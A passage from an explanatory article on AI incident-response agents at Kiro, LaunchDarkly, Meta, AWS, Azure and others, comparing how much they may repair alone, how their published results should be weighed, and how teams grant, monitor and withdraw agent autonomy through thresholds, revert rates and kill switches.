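In an earlier incident, more evidence changed the diagnosis. An alarm seemed to show that one model had run out of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that handled the request and found 96.5% of the errors in two groups. (Somarouthu also says the other groups had no errors, which leaves 3.5% unexplained.) This pattern led to the discovery of a hidden bug in software the service relied on. Automatically adding capacity for the whole model would have missed the bug.

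Engineers correct the agent when it goes wrong, and the system adds each correction to every later session. Somarouthu reports hundreds of corrections and thousands of completed runs. These numbers don't give an error rate, because engineers may miss some mistakes and may correct others that did no harm. Reusing corrections is also risky because a false one could mislead every later investigation, and the program that saves them once accepted whatever text was pending.

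The agent now drafts some repairs too, including code fixes and changes to alarm settings. A person must review all of them.

### From an alert to a proposed patch at LaunchDarkly

LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, automates more of the repair and gives the on-call engineer a finished patch. Its *Stories from the Factory Floor*, also a company's own account, describes three agents that pass work to one another through tickets.

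The first agent investigates alerts and failed releases. If it has medium or high confidence that an incident is real and fixable, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket. The second agent checks the plan against the original evidence and can approve it, rewrite it, or reject it and call a person. The third carries out the approved plan, opens a pull request and requests a review from the on-call engineer. The company uses a stronger model where mistakes have serious consequences and a cheaper one to write the code.

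The medium-or-high rule is a confidence threshold expressed in words instead of a number, and it is applied before any patch exists. To set the threshold by cost, the team would have to record how often medium-confidence tickets lead to a correct patch. With the earlier figures of $600 in value for a correct repair and $150 in cost for a review, medium-confidence patches would be worth showing to reviewers if more than a quarter were correct and reviewers caught the rest.

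Other causes of deferral are unrelated to confidence. The third agent can only change repositories on a fixed list, so plans that involve other code stall. Failures in scheduled browser tests usually end as "insufficient evidence" because the agents can't access the screenshots and logs that would explain them. Both limits are easier to enforce than a threshold on an agent's self-reported confidence. Giving the agents access to those screenshots and logs should help more than adjusting the threshold.

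LaunchDarkly's system moves ambiguous, unsafe or recurring fixes to a "Waiting" column, adds a comment saying what someone needs to check, and alerts the on-call engineer. LaunchDarkly considered using the existing "Won't Fix" label for these cases, but this would have broken the system's duplicate detection, so tickets that need a person's attention have to be marked differently from those a person has already declined.

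### What the systems may do alone

The table compares the main systems. Its "Published results" column includes daily.dev's *AWS announces general availability of DevOps Agent for automated incident investigation*, which repeats figures from the product's preview.

| System | What it repairs | What it may do alone | What triggers deferral | Published results | Who reports them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
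| Meta's test-repair agent | Code behind failing tests | Edit code, run tests, propose a patch | Every patch needs review | 25.5% of patches merged | Maddila and colleagues, at Meta |
| Meta's root-cause system (2024) | Nothing directly; it looks for causes | Suggest five code changes | Engineers make every repair; it withholds low-confidence answers | Cause in the top five for 42% of past incidents | Meta |
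| Meta's incident agent (2026) | Live services | Investigate and propose repairs | Most repairs need approval; supervised action is just beginning | Median time to mitigation down from 9.5 to 3.8 hours | Mitra, at Meta |
| Netflix's Pensive | Failed data jobs | Retry temporary failures and fix some memory errors | Errors it can't handle automatically | 56% of memory errors resolved | Parsers VC, secondhand |
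| Azure SRE Agent | Cloud services | Any permitted action in Autonomous mode | Review mode or a missing permission | None in the guide to its modes | Microsoft |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Cloud services | Investigate and write a plan | Every change; it refuses deletions | Up to 75% faster resolution; 94% accuracy on causes | daily.dev, from the preview |
| Kiro's incident agent | Kiro's own servers | Read data and post a diagnosis | Every repair needs a person | One diagnosis in under 14 minutes | Somarouthu, at Kiro |
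| LaunchDarkly's three agents | Causes of alerts and failed releases | Investigate and propose a patch | Low confidence, a rejected plan, or code off the list | A description of the process | LaunchDarkly |

Automation has gone furthest in investigation. Meta's *DrP* (2025) describes a platform that automates engineers' investigation procedures and runs 50,000 analyses a day for more than 300 teams. A wrong analysis can waste an engineer's time or lead them to the wrong repair, but it doesn't change the service.

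Nearly all the figures come from the companies that built the systems, and the figures measure different things. Even AWS's 94% and Meta's 40%, which both describe how often an agent finds the cause, cover different incidents and may define a correct answer differently. "Up to 75%" is the best result and is little guide to the usual one.

The fall in Meta's median from 9.5 to 3.8 hours is more informative, though other changes during the year could have contributed. The median would also barely move if one repair in 100 extended an outage by a week, yet the harm from that repair could outweigh the benefit of the faster recoveries.

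### How many organisations let AI act?

In the May 2026 survey mentioned earlier, the analyst firm TheCube Research asked 330 IT professionals about AI in networking decisions. TechTarget reports that 60% used AI for recommendations and started the automation by hand, while 28.5% used it for autonomous actions. Another 10% used it only for recommendations, and 1.2% used it only for alerts, down from about 20% in earlier surveys.

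Even if the 330 respondents were a random sample, the 28.5% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. A larger problem is that "autonomous" can mean different things to different respondents. Someone who lets AI restart a stuck device once a month counts the same as someone who lets it reroute traffic all day. We can't tell from the answers how many actions the systems take, how often those actions are wrong, or whether a confidence score or a fixed permission controls them. The answers are also about networking, and the same companies may be stricter about code repair.

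A second survey in the same article, by the analyst firm Omdia, found that 81% of 400 IT and security professionals were using, piloting or planning to use agents in IT operations. This figure combines working systems with plans, so it is even weaker evidence of how many agents act alone.

### How a system earns more freedom

The safest way to start is with a trial run in which the system investigates real incidents and records what it would have done, while engineers handle them as usual. Meta's comparison between its agent and senior engineers works this way. However, nobody sees the result of a repair that was proposed but not made. If the agent proposed a rollback and the engineer restarted the service instead, the rollback might also have worked, or it might have made things worse.

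Next, the system can propose repairs for people to approve. Microsoft suggests doing this for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the kinds of incident where the team always approves the agent's proposal. Four weeks may be too short. If a team has approved the same kind of restart 20 times without a failure, then by the rule of three it can conclude that the failure rate is below about 15%, which is enough for a threshold of 0.85 but not 0.90.

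An approval doesn't prove that the repair worked, because people may approve requests without reading them. The team should record whether the fault stayed fixed and whether anyone had to reverse the repair.

Evidence for a high threshold takes much longer to collect than evidence for a low one. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, an Amazon study of an agent that guides operators through repairs, covered 232 incidents in 17 weeks, or about 14 a week. At that rate, if every incident produced a relevant repair that worked, a team could collect enough evidence to support a threshold of 0.90 in just over two weeks. It would need about 22 weeks for 0.99 and more than four years for 0.999.

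A company can start by automating repairs where mistakes do the least harm. Pinterest built a system that retries data jobs with more memory when they run out. According to thenote.app, the rollout began with one-off jobs and then added scheduled jobs in tiers. Meta is also gradually giving its incident agent more authority. The agent still mostly proposes causes to engineers, but Meta has begun to let it carry out low-risk, reversible actions, such as configuration rollbacks, during business hours and under supervision. Engineers are then available if a rollback fails, but acting alone would help most at night, when engineers are slowest to respond.

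### Taking that freedom away

A team can detect that automatic repairs are getting worse by tracking the revert rate, the share of repairs that someone later reverses. Suppose people normally reverse 2% of repairs, and the team returns to manual approval if they reverse more than five in any batch of 100. If the rate is still 2%, a batch will trigger the rule by chance about 1.5% of the time. If the rate rises to 10%, the first batch will trigger it about 94% of the time. By then the system will have released an average of eight extra bad repairs, which cost $12,000 at $1,500 each. For riskier repairs, the team may have reason to stop after a single reversal.

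The revert rate doesn't count wrong repairs that nobody notices, such as the patch that silently skips refunds, so a team also needs to inspect a sample of the repairs that nobody reverted.

In an emergency, the operator has to be able to stop all automated changes at once. In December 2024, a configuration change at Meta caused a routing failure in every region, and a rollback couldn't restore a clean state because the routing was already inconsistent. Mitra says Meta halted software releases and disabled its self-healing systems to prevent further damage. Automation that works well on separate faults can do harm when many components fail together, as AWS's storage machines did in 2011.

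Some products make it easier than others to stop an agent from making changes on its own. AWS DevOps Agent has a single setting that turns changes on or off. In Azure SRE Agent, each scheduled task keeps its own mode, so switching the agent's general setting back to Review apparently doesn't change existing Autonomous tasks. Removing the agent's permissions may be quicker. Even in Autonomous mode, an agent without permission to make a change has to ask for temporary access, according to *Run modes*, a second version of Microsoft's guide.

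A model change is another reason to withdraw permissions, at least until the team has checked the new version. At Kiro, engineers can change the model through a setting, without rebuilding the system. Resolve AI's *Building agents for on-call and incidents?* calls an upgrade without measurement "a blind migration". The company sells incident agents, so it has an interest in making this sound hard, but it recommends reasonable tests, including cases where the right answer is "I don't know" and a check of the agent's calibration.

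The team can run both models on past incidents and compare them for each type of repair. If the old model was right on 180 of 200 incidents and the new one on 186, the new model could still fail on eight that the old one got right. If most of those eight were rollbacks that the system performs alone, the upgrade would make automatic rollbacks more dangerous even though the overall score improved.

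A test on old incidents also has to hide their known causes from the system. Kiro's agent searches an archive of closed tickets at the start of each investigation, so in such a test it could look up the cause. Meta tested the model in its 2024 system with only the information available when each investigation began.
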